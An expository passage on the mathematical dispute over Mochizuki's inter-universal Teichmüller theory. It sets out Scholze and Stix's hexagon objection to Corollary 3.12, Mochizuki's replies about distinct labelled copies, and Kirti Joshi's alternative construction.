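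Much of the discussion was about whether the theory needs separate, labelled copies of the same object. Scholze described it two years later in the comments under Peter Woit's blog post *Latest on abc* (2020). He wrote that Mochizuki led the discussion and wanted to settle the matter of copies before adding anything more complicated. Mochizuki started with the perfection of a ring, an example from ordinary algebra. If a prime p equals 0 in a ring, the map that sends x to x^p respects addition as well as multiplication. Joining infinitely many copies of the ring by this map produces a new ring in which every element has a p-th root. Mochizuki thought the copies had to be distinct. To Scholze and Stix, one ring and one map, applied repeatedly, seemed enough. The two sides agreed to treat this as a difference in psychology and to look for a place in IUT where the choice affected the mathematics.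 According to Scholze, they never found one.

The exposition of Theorem 3.11 went more smoothly. By Mochizuki's account, Scholze and Stix did not dispute that the multiradial algorithm is valid, but they doubted that it has any substantial content.

At the end of the fourth day, Scholze and Stix presented what became the main objection in their report. They argued that the proof of Corollary 3.12 compares numbers on several scales, and that no choice of conversions between the scales is both consistent and useful. On the fifth day, Mochizuki answered that the scales agree, up to the "blurring" that the indeterminacies introduce. Neither side convinced the other. Mochizuki writes that time ran short that afternoon, and that in his experience real progress in understanding IUT takes months of discussion. Scholze told Quanta Magazine that the objection is not very technical and that other number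 theorists could have followed the whole week's discussions.

### One curve in place of many theaters

Scholze and Stix describe only the parts of IUT that they need to state their objection, and they simplify even these drastically. They anticipate the complaint that this discards the interesting mathematics, and they give four reasons for simplifying. First, Mochizuki agreed in Kyoto that some of the simplifications were harmless. Second, the discussions there were only slightly more sophisticated than the simplified account, and he agreed that Scholze and Stix had understood the deeper parts of the theory. Third, he could not convince them during the week that the boldest simplifications were not allowed. Fourth, they are certain that the problem would remain if one restored every subtlety.

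Two of these four reasons appeal to Mochizuki's agreement, which he disputes. He says that when he told Scholze and Stix they could consider a modified theory if they wished, they sometimes took him to mean that it would still work. The third reason puts the burden of proof on Mochizuki, and the fourth is a statement of confidence. The simplifications therefore have to be judged on their mathematical merits.

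The main one concerns Hodge theaters. All the data in a theater come from a single elliptic curve with its origin removed, called X. X has exactly two symmetries: the identity and negation, which sends each point P to −P. Scholze and Stix use several results from the first IUT paper to show that a Hodge theater also has exactly two symmetries, and that any two theaters built from the same initial data are isomorphic. The category of these theaters is therefore equivalent to the category of curves isomorphic to X, so theaters correspond to curves, and isomorphisms between theaters correspond to isomorphisms between curves. Choosing another theater then amounts to choosing another copy of X, and one might as well use X itself.

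Taylor Dupuy, a mathematician who has co-written papers on the statement of Corollary 3.12, objected under Woit's post that an equivalence of this kind proves little. The whole numbers under addition also have exactly two symmetries, leaving every number alone and changing every sign. By the same criterion, the category of their copies is equivalent to the category of Hodge theaters, yet nobody would replace a theater with the whole numbers. Scholze replied that the passage between theaters and curves is explicit in both directions, and that the equivalence bears on the disputed step because Mochizuki's argument depends on choosing different theaters. Dupuy's example shows that counting symmetries isn't enough, but it doesn't identify anything in a second theater that a second copy of X would lack.

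### No visible work for anabelian geometry

A similar argument applies to the fundamental groups, which Mochizuki uses in place of the curves. Mochizuki himself proved that, for the curves in question, every isomorphism between the fundamental groups of two curves (up to a harmless ambiguity called conjugation) comes from exactly one isomorphism between the curves. Two groups therefore cannot correspond in ways that the curves do not. Scholze and Stix write that they "could not find the point where it is essential to work with fundamental groups".

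Scholze and Stix do note that the Galois groups of p-adic fields and the unit groups are exceptions, because they have extra symmetries, which Ind1 and Ind2 allow for. But they did not see the Galois groups' extra symmetries play a critical role in the argument.

Scholze later turned this into a challenge to produce a certain kind of diagram. A diagram of maps commutes if every route between the same two points gives the same result. If the loose identifications in IUT are necessary, he argued, some relevant diagram should commute when one allows for the ambiguity but not when one identifies the copies in the obvious way. Under Woit's post, Dupuy offered a small artificial example, made of two maps from a single point into a p-adic field. Scholze accepted that some diagrams behave like this, but he had asked for one that matters to the proof.

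The log-link is the most natural place to look for a reason to use separate copies of the field, and a commenter with the initials UF suggested it. The p-adic logarithm does not preserve ring structure, so identifying the rings on its two sides along the identity would seem to cause a contradiction. Scholze answered that loosening the identification does not help, because any symmetry of the fundamental group only replaces a ring with an isomorphic ring, and the logarithm is still not a map of rings. One must accept that the logarithm and the identity are different maps, which is possible with one copy of the field as well as with two.

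In 2020 Kirti Joshi asserted in his first preprint on the theory that non-isomorphic curves of the relevant kind can share a fundamental group. Scholze said that if this were true, he could see how Mochizuki's strategy might have some chance of success. The assertion contradicted Mochizuki's theorem, and Joshi withdrew it.

### Numbers and bare generators

Even if these simplifications are right, they show only that the theory is more elaborate than it needs to be. Scholze and Stix say the error comes from using the word "pilot" for two different things, which they call concrete and abstract pilot objects.

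A concrete pilot consists of numbers in a p-adic field. These are roots of q for the q-pilot and their j²-th powers for the Θ-pilot with label j, so the degree of that Θ-pilot is j² times the degree of the q-pilot.

To get an abstract pilot, take the set of such a number's powers and keep only the way they multiply. Every set of this kind has the same structure as 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on under addition. For example, the powers of 2 are 1, 2, 4, 8, …, and the powers of 16, which is 2 to the power 2², are 1, 16, 256, 4096, …. Sending 2 to 16, 4 to 256 and 8 to 4096 matches the two lists perfectly. The match shows only that 2 and 16 are each the first number after 1 in their own lists, not that they or their logarithms are equal.

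The abstract pilot is this bare generator, and the Θ-link matches the abstract Θ-pilot of the left theater with the abstract q-pilot of the right one. No one disputes that this match is possible, since any two such generators correspond. But the match alone contains no information about the sizes of the theta values. Scholze wrote in 2020 that the abstract set of powers retains no information about the theta value it came from.

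To prove the corollary, Mochizuki needs to get back from generators to sizes. As Scholze and Stix read the end of his proof, the Θ-link identifies the abstract pilots, and the multiradial algorithm is supposed to turn this into an identification of the concrete pilots, up to the indeterminacies, from which the inequality follows directly. They place the problem towards the end of Step (xi), where Mochizuki writes that one reaches the inequality by interpreting the preceding discussion in the notation of the corollary.

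### Round the hexagon

To test that step, Scholze and Stix wrote down every copy of the real line on which the argument measures a pilot. There are six, three for each theater, counting the lines for the various labels j together. For Reyssat's triple with ℓ = 7, the q-pilot has degree about 4.5, and the theta value with label j = 3 has degree 9 times that, or about 40.3.

| Copy of the real line | Left theater (Θ), j = 3 | Right theater (q) |
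|---|---|---|
| Line of the abstract pilot | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Line of the concrete pilot | 40.3 | 4.5 |
| Ordinary real numbers | 40.3 | 4.5 |

Six maps join these copies in a ring. The Θ-link is at the top, and the equality of the two copies of the ordinary real numbers is at the bottom. On each side, one map goes from the abstract pilot's line to the concrete pilot's line, and another goes from there to the ordinary real numbers.

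Start at the top left with the abstract Θ-pilot and go round clockwise.

1. The Θ-link takes the abstract Θ-pilot to the abstract q-pilot.
2. On the right, the abstract q-pilot stands for the concrete one, the root of q. The value is 4.5 on both lines, so this map needs no rescaling.
3. The concrete q-pilot has degree 4.5 as an ordinary real number.
4. The bottom edge takes 4.5 on the right to 4.5 on the left.
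5. Going up the left side, one comes to the line of the concrete Θ-pilot. The pilot sits at 40.3 on this line, so 4.5 is only a ninth of it.
6. The last map leads back to the abstract line. If the abstract Θ-pilot is to represent the theta value, this map must take the whole of one to the whole of the other, so it takes a ninth of the concrete pilot to a ninth of the abstract pilot.

The loop started with the whole abstract pilot and ended with a ninth of it. For a general label j, the discrepancy is a factor of j². Scholze and Stix call this monodromy, the change in a quantity when it is carried round a closed loop. Each measuring stick is compatible with its neighbours, but the sticks are not all compatible around the whole ring. Stix compared this, in conversation with Quanta Magazine, to Escher's staircase, which keeps climbing yet ends below its starting point.

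The loop closes if the last map leaves the value 4.5 unchanged. A natural way of putting a scale on each abstract line gives both abstract pilots the value 4.5, as in the table. But with this choice, the abstract Θ-pilot no longer records the degree of the theta value, and the factor of 9 disappears from the argument. The squares are therefore incompatible with a consistent set of scales.

A single abstract pilot has to represent theta values with factors 1, 4 and 9 at once, so the left side of the ring is inconsistent by itself. Scholze and Stix allow that Mochizuki can arguably repair this by using the average over the labels, 14/3, but there is still a mismatch of a factor of 14/3 round the whole ring.

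Another way to avoid the inconsistency is to cut the ring by never using one of the six maps. Dupuy proposed this in the comments under Woit's post, placing the cut between the abstract Θ-pilot and the actual theta values on the left. In his reading, Mochizuki never requires both normalisations at once. Scholze agreed that such a cut removes the inconsistency, but he thought it also removed the theta values from the proof, because the Θ-link would then connect the q-pilot to a generator with no size. Mochizuki has to bring the theta values back somewhere. Dupuy said that Mochizuki does this through anabelian geometry, but that he did not clearly understand how. He had been discussing the comparison between the theta region and the q-pilot with Mochizuki, Hoshi and others since 2017, and described himself and Emmanuel Lepage, who was also studying the theory, as "stumped". His doubt carries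 more weight than most because he was arguing against Scholze at the time.

### The inequality without the squares

Scholze and Stix conclude that consistent scales force one to drop the j² from the right side of Corollary 3.12. Recall that, in their approximate version, this side is the average over j of j·d − j²·deg(q)/(2ℓ), where d measures the ramification of the number field. Without the squares it becomes the average of

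j·d − deg(q)/(2ℓ).

The average of j is (ℓ + 1)/4, so the corollary now reads

−deg(q)/(2ℓ) ≤ ((ℓ + 1)/4)·d − deg(q)/(2ℓ).

The same term stands on both sides. Cancel it, divide by (ℓ + 1)/4, and what remains is

0 ≤ d.

This is true of every number field, because d is never negative. It contains no information about the elliptic curve, whose parameter q no longer appears.

For Reyssat's curve with ℓ = 7, the inequality with the squares is −4.5 ≤ 2d − 20.9, which requires d to be at least 8.2. Here d is 0, so the omitted conductor term, about 8.9, has to supply the 8.2. Without the squares, the inequality is −4.5 ≤ 2d − 4.5, and an inequality of this form holds for any curve, however large its q.

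Mochizuki replied on the last day that the hexagon commutes once the blurring is taken into account. Scholze and Stix answer that the blurring would then have to be by a factor of at least order ℓ². For the averaged diagram to commute, the blurring must cover the average of the j². For ℓ = 7 this average is about 4.67. For ℓ = 101 the labels run from 1 to 50, and the average of their squares is 858.5. If the size of the Θ-pilot is known only up to a factor of 858.5, it cannot be distinguished from the size of the q-pilot, and the inequality again reduces to 0 ≤ d. A larger ℓ requires a larger factor. Since ℓ is at least the square root of the curve's height, the required factor, roughly ℓ²/12, grows at least in proportion to the height that Mochizuki wants to bound.

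This is the least developed part of Scholze and Stix's report. It takes up one sentence, which they introduce with "it seems to us", and they do not calculate how large the indeterminacies are. In Mochizuki's account, the blurring is an added amount limited by the ramification of the field, not a factor. For Reyssat's curve, it has to supply the same 16.4 on either description. Whether it yields a bound on q depends on how it changes from one curve to another. It does if the ramification and the conductor limit it, but not if it can grow in proportion to deg(q). Scholze and Stix's hexagon shows that the link between the pilots gives no reason to expect such a limit, so a proof of the corollary has to establish it in some other way.

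Scholze has also argued that if all the copies are interchangeable, the indeterminacy Ind2 has no purpose and one can leave it out. This would reduce the blurring and sharpen the final inequality so much, he wrote under Woit's post, that the resulting form of abc is known to be false. Mochizuki's defenders therefore need to show where the argument fails without Ind2. Dupuy answered that nobody had yet stated precisely how to reduce the theory to a single group, and that without such a statement Scholze's argument is not a counterexample.

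### What Scholze and Stix claim

In their report, Scholze and Stix claim that Mochizuki's papers contain no proof of abc, and that the problem is so severe that "small modifications will not rescue the proof strategy". Stix called it a "serious, unfixable gap" when he spoke to Quanta Magazine.

Scholze and Stix argue that Mochizuki's reasoning leads to an empty inequality, different from the one in Corollary 3.12. They do not claim that the inequality in Corollary 3.12 or the abc conjecture is false. Scholze said in 2018 that the conjecture was still open and that anybody had a chance of proving it.

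They do not reject Theorem 3.11 either. In a footnote, they say that under their simplifications the theorem "does not become false, but trivial". Scholze later illustrated this with the theorem's first part, where the algorithm takes data about p-adic fields, essentially their Galois groups, and outputs values that include the theta values of a particular elliptic curve. Mochizuki fixes this curve at the start of the first paper, so the algorithm can look up the theta values there. The output looks miraculous only because the input itself contains no trace of the curve. On this view, the theorem is correct but does not help prove the corollary.

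Another limit is that the hexagon proves only a conditional theorem. In Dupuy's restatement, there is a contradiction if one may identify the Hodge theaters and if one gives both pilots their concrete degrees at the same time. Mochizuki rejects both assumptions. The contradiction is the equation ℓ(ℓ + 1)/12 = 1, which holds for no prime except 3, when j = 1 is the only label. Scholze conceded under Woit's post that he could not completely pin down the point of failure, because Mochizuki's last step is too obscure. He can show that the argument fails on the reading he finds natural, and he knows of no other reading on which it works. Kiran Kedlaya of the University of California, San Diego, who had studied the papers in depth, told Quanta Magazine in 2018 that Scholze and Stix had found a way in which the argument cannot work, and that if the argument is correct, it has to do something "a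 lot more subtle".

That shows that the published text doesn't contain a proof in the ordinary sense, since a qualified reader has to be able to tell from a proof which identifications it uses. But it doesn't rule out a proof along these lines. Scholze left some room for one in 2018, when he said that the papers should not count as a proof until Mochizuki had revised them substantially and explained the key step much better.

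### Scholze's statements since 2018

Mochizuki did not make the changes Scholze had asked for. In April 2020, when Kyoto University announced that PRIMS would publish the papers, Scholze told Nature that his judgment "has not changed in any way". The same month he joined the discussion on Woit's blog, where he went further than the report and said that nothing like Mochizuki's method could work.

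He also separated three criticisms that the report had combined: replacing curves with their fundamental groups is unnecessary, using infinitely many copies of those groups is unnecessary, and the identifications of the various real lines are inconsistent. Only the inconsistency is an actual mistake. He stressed the other two because a reader who saw only the hexagon might think that Mochizuki had built powerful machinery and made an error at the end, and that someone might finish the argument differently. If the groups and the copies contribute nothing, there is no powerful machinery to use in another argument.

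In 2021, Scholze reviewed the published papers for zbMATH, a database of mathematical literature. He wrote that the concerns he had raised in 2017 and 2018 "have not been addressed in the published version". zbMATH temporarily took the review down because it had posted an unfinished version, then restored it.

Some readers who have spent years on the theory have come to agree with Scholze. In the Reciprocity Project's *The Problem With Inter-Universal Teichmüller Theory*, a writer who visited Mochizuki several times and attended a few conferences on IUT says they came to agree with Scholze and Stix's basic criticisms.

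## The central crux: whether identical copies may be identified

Scholze and Stix treat all the copies of an object in IUT as one object. Mochizuki answers that the contradiction they derive comes from this identification, not from his theory. He argued this at length in his 2019 report on the Kyoto discussions and has restated it several times since.

### What Mochizuki concedes

Mochizuki accepts the calculation behind the hexagon. He writes that within a single ring structure, matching q^(j²) with q is incompatible with computing degrees, unless every degree is allowed to be off by a factor of j², which would make the degrees meaningless. He says there is "absolutely no dispute whatsoever" about this, and calls it the starting point of IUT and his reason for giving each side of the Θ-link its own ring structure.

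Mochizuki also accepts the term "monodromy", but he says the loop exists only because Scholze and Stix have joined the two ends of the link, just as a line segment becomes a loop only when its endpoints are glued together.

Mochizuki argues that one can always derive a contradiction by identifying things that an argument treats as distinct. In *Report on the Current Situation Surrounding Inter-Universal Teichmüller Theory (IUT)*, Mochizuki (2025) gives the example of identifying 2 and 3, which turns 1 + 2 = 3 into 1 + 3 = 3. This shows that 2 and 3 are different, not that addition is faulty. He was replying to an article by James Douglas Boyd, which had faulted IUT for failing when its labels are removed. The example answers Boyd's objection but not Scholze and Stix's, because no isomorphism makes 2 and 3 interchangeable in arithmetic, whereas any two Hodge theaters built from the same data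 are isomorphic.

A better example in the 2019 report uses two positive numbers, A and B. The definition −2B = −A corresponds to the Θ-link, and the theorem −2B ≤ −2A + 1 corresponds to Theorem 3.11. Together they give −A ≤ −2A + 1, so A ≤ 1, which corresponds to Corollary 3.12. Setting A = B turns the definition into −2A = −A, which no positive number satisfies.

Setting A = B in the theorem alone, though, gives −2A ≤ −2A + 1, or 0 ≤ 1, which is true but empty, like the 0 ≤ d that Scholze and Stix arrive at. If A and B are separate, the theorem has content, so it can be false. For example, A = 10 and B = 5 satisfy the definition, but the theorem would then become −10 ≤ −19. A proof of the theorem has to rule out such pairs, which the definition alone cannot do.

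In IUT, A and B come from the same elliptic curve. They are equal when each is measured in the real numbers of its own theater, and differ only when a measurement is carried across the Θ-link. The risk is proving the inequality for measurements made within each theater, where it has no content, and then reading it as a comparison across the link. Scholze and Stix object, in effect, that Mochizuki does this.

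### "And" versus "or"

Mochizuki (2021) puts the reply in terms of elementary logic in *On the Essential Logical Structure of Inter-Universal Teichmüller Theory*. He calls the mathematicians who think the copies superfluous the "redundant copies school". In his account, the Θ-link is a logical "and", meaning that one abstract object is both the Θ-pilot for the left ring structure and the q-pilot for the right one. He says that removing the labels replaces the "and" with an "or".

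Suppose, for example, that an object has the value −2h on one real line and −h on a second, for some positive h. Both statements can hold because the lines are distinct. Now suppose an algorithm re-expresses the first value on the second line and gives an upper bound of −2h + 1 for it. The object's value on the second line is −h, so −h ≤ −2h + 1, and h is at most 1.

With only one line, the object cannot have both values, so its value is −2h or −h, and the conclusion weakens to "−h ≤ −2h + 1 or −h ≤ −h". The second inequality always holds, so the conclusion places no restriction on h. In Mochizuki's scheme, the indeterminacies add further alternatives to the description of the Θ-pilot, but this does not invalidate the argument as long as every step preserves the "and" between the two sides.

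Mochizuki uses Pythagoras's theorem, x² + y² = z², as an analogy. He imagines a community convinced that the theorem says x²·y² = z². For the triangle with sides 3, 4 and 5, this would mean that 144 = 25, so the community declares the theorem false. Its refutation is correct but concerns a different statement. Mochizuki says that Scholze and Stix have likewise refuted a theory that isn't his.

The logic is fair, but anyone who doubts the version with the plus sign can look up a proof of it. To meet the objection, Mochizuki would have to show that the "and" holds through to the final comparison. The algorithm must locate the q-pilot itself on the right-hand line, with its value of −h, and not just something isomorphic to it, since all abstract pilots are isomorphic.

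### The simplified link of the last afternoon

Mochizuki's most specific reply concerns a modified Θ-link that Scholze and Stix proposed on the last afternoon in Kyoto. It matches the units, and the Galois groups acting on them, by the identity, which removes Ind1 and Ind2. It matches the powers of q separately, as though they belonged to an unrelated copy of the field.

Mochizuki objects that the units and the powers of q both come from the multiplication of a single field. Once one fixes how the units on the two sides correspond, one can rebuild the whole field from them, because every small enough number is a difference of two units. Matching the units by the identity therefore matches the fields the same way, and the identity does not send q^(j²) to q when j is greater than 1.

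Scholze and Stix avoid the difficulty by separating the powers of q from the units. Mochizuki instead keeps them together and allows every isomorphism between the units that is compatible with the Galois groups. He says the multiradial algorithm works only when both kinds of data come from the same ring structure, so it cannot be applied to their modified link. If he is right, a contradiction found there has no bearing on IUT.

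He illustrates the point with two ways of making the same plane into the complex numbers. In the first, multiplication by i takes the vector e₁ = (1, 0) to e₂ = (0, 1). In the second, it takes e₁ to t·e₂, where t is a positive number below 1. For t = ½, the identity map stretches the vertical direction by a factor of 2, as measured in the two complex structures. If one treats the plane's two axes as unrelated lines, one can still match e₁ with e₁ and e₂ with e₂, but the factor of 2 is lost because it was a relation between the axes.

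The example shows how a simplification can destroy the quantity one wants to compute. But a reader can put both structures on one plane, write down the map between them and calculate the stretch without any rule about identifying copies. In IUT, moreover, the distortion is known from the start to be the factor j². Mochizuki promises a second computation that limits how large the distortion can appear, and the plane example has no counterpart to that computation.

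### When one may identify copies

Mathematicians ordinarily may replace an object with an isomorphic one, provided that they fix the isomorphism and rewrite every other map to match. If the chosen isomorphisms form no loops, there is only one route between any two copies, so no conflict can arise. If they form loops, as in the hexagon, different routes can give different answers.

Another of Mochizuki's examples shows the danger of identifying isomorphic fields. Let λ be the real cube root of 2 and ω a non-real cube root of 1. The rational numbers together with λ generate one field, and the rational numbers together with ωλ generate another. There is exactly one isomorphism from the first field to the second, and it sends λ to ωλ. Both lie inside a larger field. If one identifies them and forgets that they lie in different places, one gets λ = ωλ, hence ω = 1, which is false. The usual remedy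 is to keep track of where each field lies in the larger one.

Mochizuki concludes that one must keep the labels. One could equally well use a single field generated by a cube root of 2, with two maps into the larger field, one sending the root to λ and the other sending it to ωλ. This leads to no contradiction and loses no information.

Isomorphic copies can in general be identified. Given a collection of them, one can choose a single copy and fix an isomorphism to it from each of the others. Every map between copies then becomes a map from the chosen copy to itself, and every equation between maps keeps its truth value. So an argument that is valid with labelled copies remains valid with one, as long as nobody confuses two different maps. The Θ-link becomes a map from one part of a single theater's data to another part, and it sends one generator to another. This leads to a contradiction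 only if one also requires the map to preserve degrees.

Mochizuki gives an example in which dropping the labels does change the outcome: the perfection of a ring, which the two sides had argued about in Kyoto. The example starts with the polynomials in t whose coefficients are 0 or 1, with 1 + 1 = 0, and the map that squares each polynomial. An endless chain of copies joined by this map gives an infinite ring in which t has a square root, a fourth root and so on. Taking a single copy instead and declaring each element equal to its square leaves only four elements: 0, 1, t and t + 1.

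Both calculations are correct. But a chain can have the same ring at every position, and the numbering of the positions distinguishes the first calculation from the second. Scholze and Stix's version uses one ring but keeps the numbering.

The general principle favours Scholze and Stix, since it implies that Mochizuki should be able to write his argument with one theater. But it also implies that a version with one theater is faithful only if it includes every map in the original, and a full poly-isomorphism is a whole set of maps. Mochizuki complains that they have never stated precisely, let alone proved, how their simplified theory relates to the published one. He has a point, because in their report they say they are certain but give no proof.

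### Whether labels can produce an inequality

*The Mathematics of Mutually Alien Copies* (Mochizuki 2021) compares IUT with the classical computation of the Gaussian integral, the area I under the curve e^(−x²). The computation multiplies I by a second copy of itself, written with the variable y. The product I² is the integral of e^(−x²−y²) over the whole plane, and polar coordinates show that it equals π. Setting y equal to x would instead give the integral of e^(−2x²) over a line, which is about 1.25 rather than 3.14.

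So a proof can depend on not identifying two copies of the same thing. However, this proof also relies on the copies being the same, as otherwise the product would not be I². It takes place in a plane made from two copies of one line, and every step is a calculation that a student can check.

The 2019 report has an example closer to the corollary. Let R be a region in the plane, and let S be R together with its mirror image. R stands for the Θ-pilot, S for the hull, and the mirror symmetry for the indeterminacies. With one choice of measurements, R has area 0.8 and S has area 1.2, so the logarithms of these areas are −0.22 and 0.18. The logarithms lie on separate real lines, and −0.22 on R's line is declared to correspond to −0.1 on S's line, where −0.1 stands for the log-volume of the q-pilot. This rescales one line relative to the other by a factor of about 2.2, as the Θ-link does by a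 larger factor. The inequality the corollary requires still holds, because 0.18 is greater than −0.1.

Mochizuki correctly concludes that such an inequality is consistent with the rescaling, but he guarantees the inequality by requiring the logarithm for S to be positive and the number for the q-pilot to be negative. If R instead has area 0.6 and S has area 0.8, the logarithms are −0.51 and −0.22. R still lies inside S, the labels are as distinct as before, and dividing by about 5.1 matches −0.51 with −0.1. But −0.22 is less than −0.1, so the inequality fails.

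He himself says that arbitrary regions and numbers would not work. Separate labels make it possible to state an inequality that would otherwise be empty, but whether it is true depends on the sizes involved. In Corollary 3.12 the size of the q-pilot is the unknown, so a proof must derive the inequality rather than assume it.

Mochizuki's best precedent is Fedor Bogomolov's proof of a geometric version of Szpiro's conjecture, for families of elliptic curves. Where a curve in the family degenerates, the family has a monodromy matrix with rows (1, m) and (0, 1), and m corresponds to the exponent in q^m. The matrices for m = 1, 2, 3 and so on all become equivalent if changes of basis may have real entries, so m is lost, but they remain different if only whole-number entries are allowed. Bogomolov analyses one relation among such matrices in both settings. With real matrices he gets an estimate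 that does not depend on the values of m, and with whole-number matrices he computes the height of the family from those values. Comparing the two results gives a bound on the height.

In this example, deliberately forgetting an exponent does lead to a nontrivial inequality, so the strategy behind IUT is not absurd. But whole-number matrices are real matrices, so the map from one setting to the other is simply inclusion, which is not in dispute. In IUT, the two sides dispute the corresponding comparison.

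### How others have judged the copies

David Michael Roberts, who works in category theory, the study of mathematical objects through the maps between them, had written notes on Mochizuki's report and joined the 2020 discussion under *Latest on abc*. He thought Mochizuki's idea of copies was consistent on its own, "if weird", but saw a much bigger problem in working with functors only up to isomorphism. A functor turns objects into objects and maps into maps, and an algorithm that recovers a field from a group should be one. Someone who knows its results only up to isomorphism has lost track of the particular maps between them, which are what matter in this dispute.

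Scholze made a similar point about groups. If one forgets where a group came from, one still has a group, which is more than a group known only up to isomorphism. Two such groups may have a natural isomorphism between them, and then there is no need to allow all the other isomorphisms. Scholze recalled that this distinction had seemed new to Mochizuki in Kyoto. He thought this was the main reason, a psychological one, for the full poly-isomorphisms.

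Mochizuki gives symmetry as a mathematical reason for allowing all isomorphisms. One can swap the two elements of the pair 0 < 1 only after forgetting their order. Similarly, no pair of field isomorphisms exchanges q^(j²) with q, and one can swap the two sides of the Θ-link only after forgetting their ring structures. The multiradial algorithm relies on this swap. By Mochizuki's account, though, Scholze and Stix's modified link also permits the swap, because they detach the powers of q. The case for allowing all isomorphisms therefore depends on his claim that the algorithm needs the powers of q and the units to come from one field.

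Another commenter, who signed as W, suggested how a reader who cannot follow the papers might weigh the dispute. If a critic finds an error by removing an author's unusual terminology, and the author refuses to change the terminology, saying that removing it causes errors, W considered that some evidence against the author. Roberts agreed that the refusal was worrying, and said that Mochizuki could have rewritten the papers in standard terms in the eight years since their release. Roberts also remarked that this was reasoning about the affair and not mathematics. Dupuy, who had defended Mochizuki on several points, said he regarded IUT as a programme for proving abc, and its main inequality as a conjecture until he could see the proof for himself.

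Mochizuki's supporters have tended to vouch for the theory as a whole without giving outsiders a way to check the final comparison. Mochizuki presents the conclusions of his 2019 report as Hoshi's too, and he cites Fesenko's estimate that mathematicians had verified IUT at least 30 times. Woit describes Fesenko's April 2020 essay as full of denunciations of the sceptics, including Scholze. Yamashita's survey dates from 2017, before Scholze and Stix had written down their objection.

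In his 2025 report, Mochizuki says Emmanuel Lepage could see no mathematical reason not to accept the theory. In 2020, Dupuy had described Lepage as "stumped" by that comparison. Lepage may have resolved the difficulty since, but Mochizuki doesn't say how.

The Reciprocity Project exposition of August 2026, whose author sides with Scholze and Stix, plots how far the map behind the Θ-link is from respecting addition in a finite field. It then compares the labels to Hold, a command in the program Mathematica that stops an expression from being evaluated. Hold[2+2=5] does not come out false because Mathematica never evaluates the expression inside it. The author thinks that writing †(2+2) = ‡5 avoids falsehood in the same way.

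That conveys why the labels make number theorists uneasy, but it misrepresents the Θ-link, which only matches two generators and does not assert that q^(j²) and q are equal numbers. Mochizuki is right that Scholze and Stix have never called the set-up itself contradictory. The comparison with Hold better fits the last step, which requires removing the labels and comparing two sizes. The author also holds that one can always compute number-theoretic phenomena concretely, and a concrete computation of that last step would be a good test of IUT.

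### What would move either side

To persuade Mochizuki, Scholze and Stix would have to give a dictionary that translates the published theory into their simplified one. The dictionary would have to keep the powers of q and the units together and account for the full poly-isomorphisms. They would then have to prove that any valid derivation of Corollary 3.12 translates into a valid derivation in the simplified theory, where the result is vacuous. Mochizuki has asked them and others for a precise statement of this kind. He says he has received either no reply or declarations of faith in Scholze and Stix.

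A counterexample to the form of the argument would also suffice, meaning an arrangement of labelled objects that has every property Mochizuki uses in the last step but violates the inequality, as the second pair of regions does for his own example. Scholze's claim that the theory without Ind2 proves a false form of abc could serve the same purpose if someone wrote out that version of the theory and completed the calculation.

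To persuade Scholze and Stix, Mochizuki would have to write out the last step and name every map. He would have to say on which real line the inequality holds, which map brings the hull there, and why the value −|log(q)| is one the algorithm allows. He should be able to do this with one theater and several maps, so that nobody has to accept his view of copies first. Project LANA has since condensed the question into an equation. Kirti Joshi agrees with Mochizuki that the argument needs distinct structures, and claims to have shown that they exist.

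A smaller example, simple enough to compute by hand, might also help. Two quantities would satisfy a definition like −2B = −A, and an argument of the same form as Mochizuki's would prove a bound like −2B ≤ −2A + 1, without anyone having chosen the numbers to make the bound true.

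## Kirti Joshi's third position and other attempts to rebuild the theory

Kirti Joshi, a mathematician at the University of Arizona, thinks both sides are wrong. In his view, Mochizuki's argument requires many distinct arithmetic holomorphic structures, but the IUT papers never prove that even two exist. In *Final Report on the Mochizuki-Scholze-Stix Controversy*, Joshi (2025) credits Scholze and Stix with noticing this gap but says they wrongly concluded that distinct structures cannot exist. He claims to have constructed such structures and used them to complete the proof of abc.

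### Isomorphic but distinct

Joshi models his approach on classical Teichmüller theory, from which IUT takes part of its name. Over the complex numbers, an elliptic curve is a parallelogram with opposite sides glued together. One side is 1 and the other is a complex number τ with positive imaginary part. For τ = 2i the parallelogram is a 1 by 2 rectangle, and for τ = i/2 it is a 1 by ½ rectangle. The proportions are the same, so the two curves are isomorphic. But 2i and i/2 are different points of the Teichmüller space, because a point there also depends on which side comes first.

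Isomorphic objects can count as distinct if each carries some extra data. Joshi objects that Mochizuki labels two copies as distinct without specifying the extra data.

In Joshi's theory, the extra data include a field in which to do p-adic analysis. The usual choice is C_p, which extends the p-adic numbers Q_p by adding the roots of all polynomials and then the missing limits. *FAQ about the proof of the abc-conjecture* (Joshi 2025) relies on a 2018 theorem of Kiran Kedlaya and Michael Temkin, which supplies a second field K. K has the same addition and multiplication as C_p and gives the numbers in Q_p their usual sizes, but no isomorphism between K and C_p preserves which numbers are close together.

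The numbers a + b√2, with a and b rational, roughly illustrate how this can happen. One can place them on the real line by sending √2 to 1.41… or to −1.41…. Rational numbers have the same size either way, but 1 + √2 has size about 2.41 in the first case and about 0.41 in the second. Changing the sign of √2 turns one placement into the other, but no such exchange exists for K and C_p.

An elliptic curve over Q_p can be studied over either field. Joshi proves that the two resulting analytic spaces are not isomorphic, although their fundamental groups are. Joshi (2022) uses this result to justify using Mochizuki's term "arithmetic holomorphic structures". He also uses it to answer Scholze and Stix, who invoke Mochizuki's theorem that the group determines the curve. Joshi says the theorem recovers the curve over its original p-adic field but does not recover the field K.

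Scholze and Stix's main point, though, was that a second Hodge theater contributes nothing to Mochizuki's proof, and that could still be true if K exists. In *The status of the Scholze-Stix Report*, Joshi (2024) recalls sending an early version of this result to both sides in 2020. By Joshi's account, Scholze checked the proof of the result and found it correct but denied that it had any role in Mochizuki's theory. Mochizuki and Hoshi also dismissed its relevance.

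To argue that his work is relevant, Joshi relies on a passage in the first IUT paper about relating data attached to different base points. A base point is where the loops in a fundamental group start, and for the groups Mochizuki uses, it includes a choice of field such as K. Mochizuki's papers don't keep track of this choice. Joshi also points out that his structures closely resemble "diamonds", which come from Scholze's own work. This suggests that Joshi's structures are natural, but not that Corollary 3.12 needs them.

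### A common scale for different fields

Comparing sizes in different fields requires a common scale. A field such as K has a tilt, a second field whose elements are sequences in K where each term is the p-th power of the next. Joshi fixes one tilt and considers all pairs consisting of a field K and a way of matching its tilt to the fixed one. These pairs are the points of a geometric space called a Fargues–Fontaine curve, which he treats as the Teichmüller space of a p-adic field.

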